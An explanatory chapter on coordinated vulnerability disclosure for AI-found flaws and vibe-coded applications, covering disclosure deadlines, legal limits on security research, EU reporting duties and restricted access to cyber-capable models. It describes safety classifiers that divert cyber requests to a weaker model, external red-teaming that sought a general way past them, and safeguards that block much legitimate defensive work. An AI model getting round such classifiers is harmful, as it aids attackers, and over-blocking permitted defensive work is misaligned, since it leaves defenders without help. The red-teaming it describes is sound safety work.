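Suppose a customer of the internet provider in the earlier example suspects that the invoice page lacks a permission check. She tests this as unintrusively as she can, ideally with two accounts of her own, and stops once she knows the answer. Then she looks for the company's security contact and sends a private report explaining the flaw, how to reproduce it and what damage it could do.

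After someone reports a flaw to the company, the company reproduces it, judges its severity and writes a fix, and the two agree on a publication date. If the company does nothing, the person who reported the flaw publishes it anyway once a deadline has passed.

The best-known disclosure deadline is 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days in widely used products, helped establish it. Google (2015) called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice, since another large programme allowed 120 days.

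Project Zero adopted a deadline because software makers had been slow to release fixes. Project Zero (2019) reported that makers had fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, or 96.9% in total, while 60 became public without a fix. The figure can't show how much the deadline achieved, because there was no comparison group without one and makers of famous products have staff to write fixes.

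AI is shortening these deadlines. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Her team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Both organisations argue that someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw before the deadline.

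Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about what should happen after a fix comes out. Anthropic will normally hold back the technical details for another 30 days so that users have time to install the update. Project Zero has dropped a similar delay because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. The disagreement matters mainly for software that people install, because a single fix to an online application protects all its users.

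Short deadlines also have drawbacks. Makers told Project Zero that they might fix newly reported flaws before more serious ones, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero is phasing in its change for these reasons.

Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its own 90-day deadline for publishing the flaws it finds. A few weeks after the company opened a public dashboard of its findings, the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that 10 were past the deadline and still unpublished. In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days.

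### When the owner can't act on a report

Disclosure went smoothly when Anthropic found flaws in Firefox. Anthropic filed one report with a proposed fix, and a Mozilla researcher soon got in touch and encouraged the company to send the rest in bulk.

Many other projects can't respond that quickly. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, but Anthropic knew of fixes for just 629, or about 12% of the total. Some reports were only days old, so the share should rise. But many owners of vibe-coded applications, unlike most of these maintainers, can't read their own code.

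Such an owner may not have published a security contact. A report that does arrive looks much like a scam, because a stranger is claiming that the site is broken and asking for a reply. The owner can pass the report to a coding agent but can't easily tell whether the agent's fix worked.

The deadline for publishing the flaw also puts little pressure on a hobbyist, compared with a software company that fears bad publicity. The hobbyist may have stopped checking the site's email months ago, and publishing the flaw would then mainly harm the people whose data is in the application.

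It makes sense to order the parties below by their ability to repair the flaw, though no general standard sets this order.

| Situation | Whom to tell first | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| One application has a flaw and its owner answers | The owner | Explain the intended rule and have the code fixed |
| The owner doesn't answer, but a platform hosts the application | The platform | Reach the owner through the account, or take the page offline |
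| Many applications share a flaw because of a platform's template or setting | The platform, before the owners | Repair many copies and correct the setting |
| A model repeats a flaw wherever its code runs | The model's maker, and any platform hosting affected applications | Correct future code, and repair what the platform hosts |
| Nobody answers | A national response team or another outside coordinator | Use contacts that the finder lacks |

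Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers cases where one vulnerable pattern affects many projects. Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public. From January 2027, it will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response.

That policy covers flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software. An outsider who wants to report a mistake Claude keeps making would need a different channel. In its bug bounty terms, Anthropic asks researchers to disclose nothing until it gives written permission. That condition is reasonable for a flaw in Anthropic's own services, but awkward for one that is already in thousands of other people's applications.

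Telling the platform doesn't guarantee a repair either, as the dispute over the Lovable databases showed.

### Where research becomes intrusion

Anyone may look for flaws in a program running on their own computer, if copyright and licence terms allow it. Testing someone else's live site is legally riskier, because most countries prohibit unauthorised access to computers, often with no exception for good intentions.

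In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The policy requires that the researcher access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for a flaw to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

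The customer who tested her own two accounts would have a good case under this policy, but a much worse one if she downloaded a thousand invoices to make her report more impressive. The policy is also weaker than a law because it binds only federal prosecutors and the department can change it without a vote in Congress. A state can still prosecute, and a company can still sue.

A German case shows what can happen without such a policy. A programmer investigating a problem for a client found that the company Modern Solution had left a readable database password in its software. He used the password to look at the database, which contained the data of around 700,000 shoppers, and the flaw was then reported to the company. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined him €3,000. The court held that the password protected the data even though it was easy to find. German law had no exemption for research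 at the time.

Companies can reduce this uncertainty by publishing rules for testing and promising not to take legal action against people who follow them. The owner of a vibe-coded booking site is unlikely to have heard of such rules. The legal risk therefore gives careful researchers, but not criminals, a reason to avoid the neglected applications that most need researchers' help.

Export law once caused a similar worry. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls related to *intrusion software*, which is designed to get past a computer's protections and take data or change how a program runs. Researchers feared that they would need a licence to send details of an exploit to a software maker abroad.

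In 2017 the members exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to security incidents. Disclosure here means identifying a vulnerability, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Selling the same exploit to a foreign broker who does not intend to fix the flaw is not exempt. The text is not itself law, and each country applies it through its own export rules.

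### The duty to report attacks in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers, from 11 September 2026, to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

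The Act covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, including products already on the market. A manufacturer can be one person, and the duty applies whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Someone who has an agent write a phone app and sells it in the EU under their own name therefore has the duty too, though the Act exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

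But the Act leaves out much AI-written software. It generally does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, or ordinary websites unless they support a product's functions. Manufacturers also have to report an attack only once they learn of it, which may never happen if nobody keeps access records.

More useful duties begin in December 2027, when manufacturers will need a contact address for vulnerability reports and a policy for coordinated disclosure. These would help a researcher trying to warn the maker of a vibe-coded phone app. The reporting duty is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces harm.

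### Limits on the strongest models

AI companies also try to favour defenders by controlling who can use their models for security work. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that similar abilities would soon spread to other developers, perhaps less careful ones, and that the restriction gave defenders time to repair important software first. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

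The partners used that time to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which bases the total on a survey of some of the partners. In October, though, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Nobody can say how many attacks the restriction prevented, because that would require knowing what attackers would have done with the model.

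In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests related to cyberattacks. When a classifier detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including those where classifiers for other subjects triggered the switch.

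In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, though nobody tried to evade them. Outside testers then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way past the safeguards and found none, but Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic doesn't expect the safeguards to be perfect, but wants evasion to be slow and costly enough for the company to notice before anyone does it on a large scale.

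Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including defenders, until 1 July. According to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, Anthropic added a classifier to deal with a reported weakness and accepted that it might block more harmless requests.

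OpenAI checks users instead of choosing a small group of partners. Its programme began in February 2026 and lets people verify their identity to get models that refuse less security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those who pass further checks can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that can also look for flaws in a program without its source code. Verified users are still forbidden to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems without permission, as OpenAI stated when the programme began.

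### Who gets left out?

The main objection to these limits is that they also shut out small defenders and independent researchers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that Mythos 5 widened the gap between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity, because users need both approval and a lot of money. Mythos 5 costs less than half as much as Mythos Preview, but a long search can still be expensive.

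Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements with three levels of access in October. Researchers can apply for the first level if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which newcomers lack. The second level allows authorised penetration testing, but only organisations can apply, so independent testers are excluded however skilled they are. The third is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids.

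Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work. This can affect defenders without special access, because a small company that wants to confirm a flaw in its own application may make the same request as an attacker.

The companies reply that verification is open to more people than the first restricted releases were. van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes how a classifier interrupted his work in September. He applied for access and got it the same day, though one experienced technician's success is weak evidence of how most applicants fare. OpenAI states that it doesn't think it is practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Both companies also offer free scans to open-source projects, which helps maintainers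 who couldn't pay for them.

For AI-written code, the reply is fairly convincing about finding flaws. Noticing a missing permission check doesn't require the strongest model, and several weaker models have recognised most of their own mistakes when asked. The reply is less convincing about confirming flaws, because that often requires building an exploit, which the safeguards are designed to stop.

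The free scans are also only for open-source projects, so the owner of a private vibe-coded shop gets nothing from them. Limits on one company's models do little to stop attackers who can choose another company's, as ARTEX users can.

Keeping findings secret within a restricted programme can also keep them from regulators. Project Glasswing excluded most financial supervisors, so regulators privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic later let its partners share what they found.

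### Safer defaults and review before publication

Other measures make AI-written software safer without withholding knowledge from anyone. An app-building platform can make new applications private by default and set the database to reject any request that no rule allows. These defaults protect owners who have never heard of access control. They also cause honest users little trouble, whereas a researcher may lose a day's work when an AI model blocks a request.

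The evidence for safer defaults is indirect. Standard protections probably explain why Tenzai's test applications had no exploitable SQL injection, and the Grok and ChatGPT sharing settings show how much defaults can differ. No results are available from a fair test, in which a platform would give some new users the safer setting and others the old one, then count the exposed records in each group.

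Default settings can't include a shop's own rules, so someone still has to review the code before it's published. A platform could run that review automatically and refuse to publish an application if strangers can read its customer table. The review has to test whether the table's access rule works, which Lovable's early scan didn't do.

OpenAI reported in April 2026 that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The count doesn't show how many of those vulnerabilities people would have found without the tool, or how many were in AI-written code.

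### Bounties and training

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for reporting flaws and usually gives them written permission to test. That permission makes their legal position clear, which it is not when they examine a stranger's website.

Bounties work only if the owner can tell good reports from bad ones. The curl project stopped paying rewards because people were reporting invented flaws. The reports it received later improved, probably mostly because AI tools got better, so the improvement doesn't show that rewards are useless. It suggests that a famous project can attract help without them. An obscure booking site probably can't, and its owner couldn't judge the reports.

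A platform could run one bug bounty for everything it hosts. Researchers could report all flaws in one place, and the platform would gain most from reports of recurring flaws, since one payment could lead to thousands of repairs. The terms would need to protect customers' data during testing, and customers would have to agree to the tests.

Training has less direct evidence behind it than the other measures. Bappy and colleagues' sessions suggest that even professionals need a reminder to look for security problems, but no good trial has shown which course helps people catch more flaws in AI-written code.

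Owners who can't program may need something much shorter than a course for reviewers. They can create two accounts, log in to one, and try to open a page that belongs to the other. They can also try to log in with the wrong password. These tests would have caught the invoice flaw and the sign-in page that never checked a password, and neither requires reading code. A building platform could ask every owner to run both tests before publishing, then measure whether fewer applications go online with these flaws.
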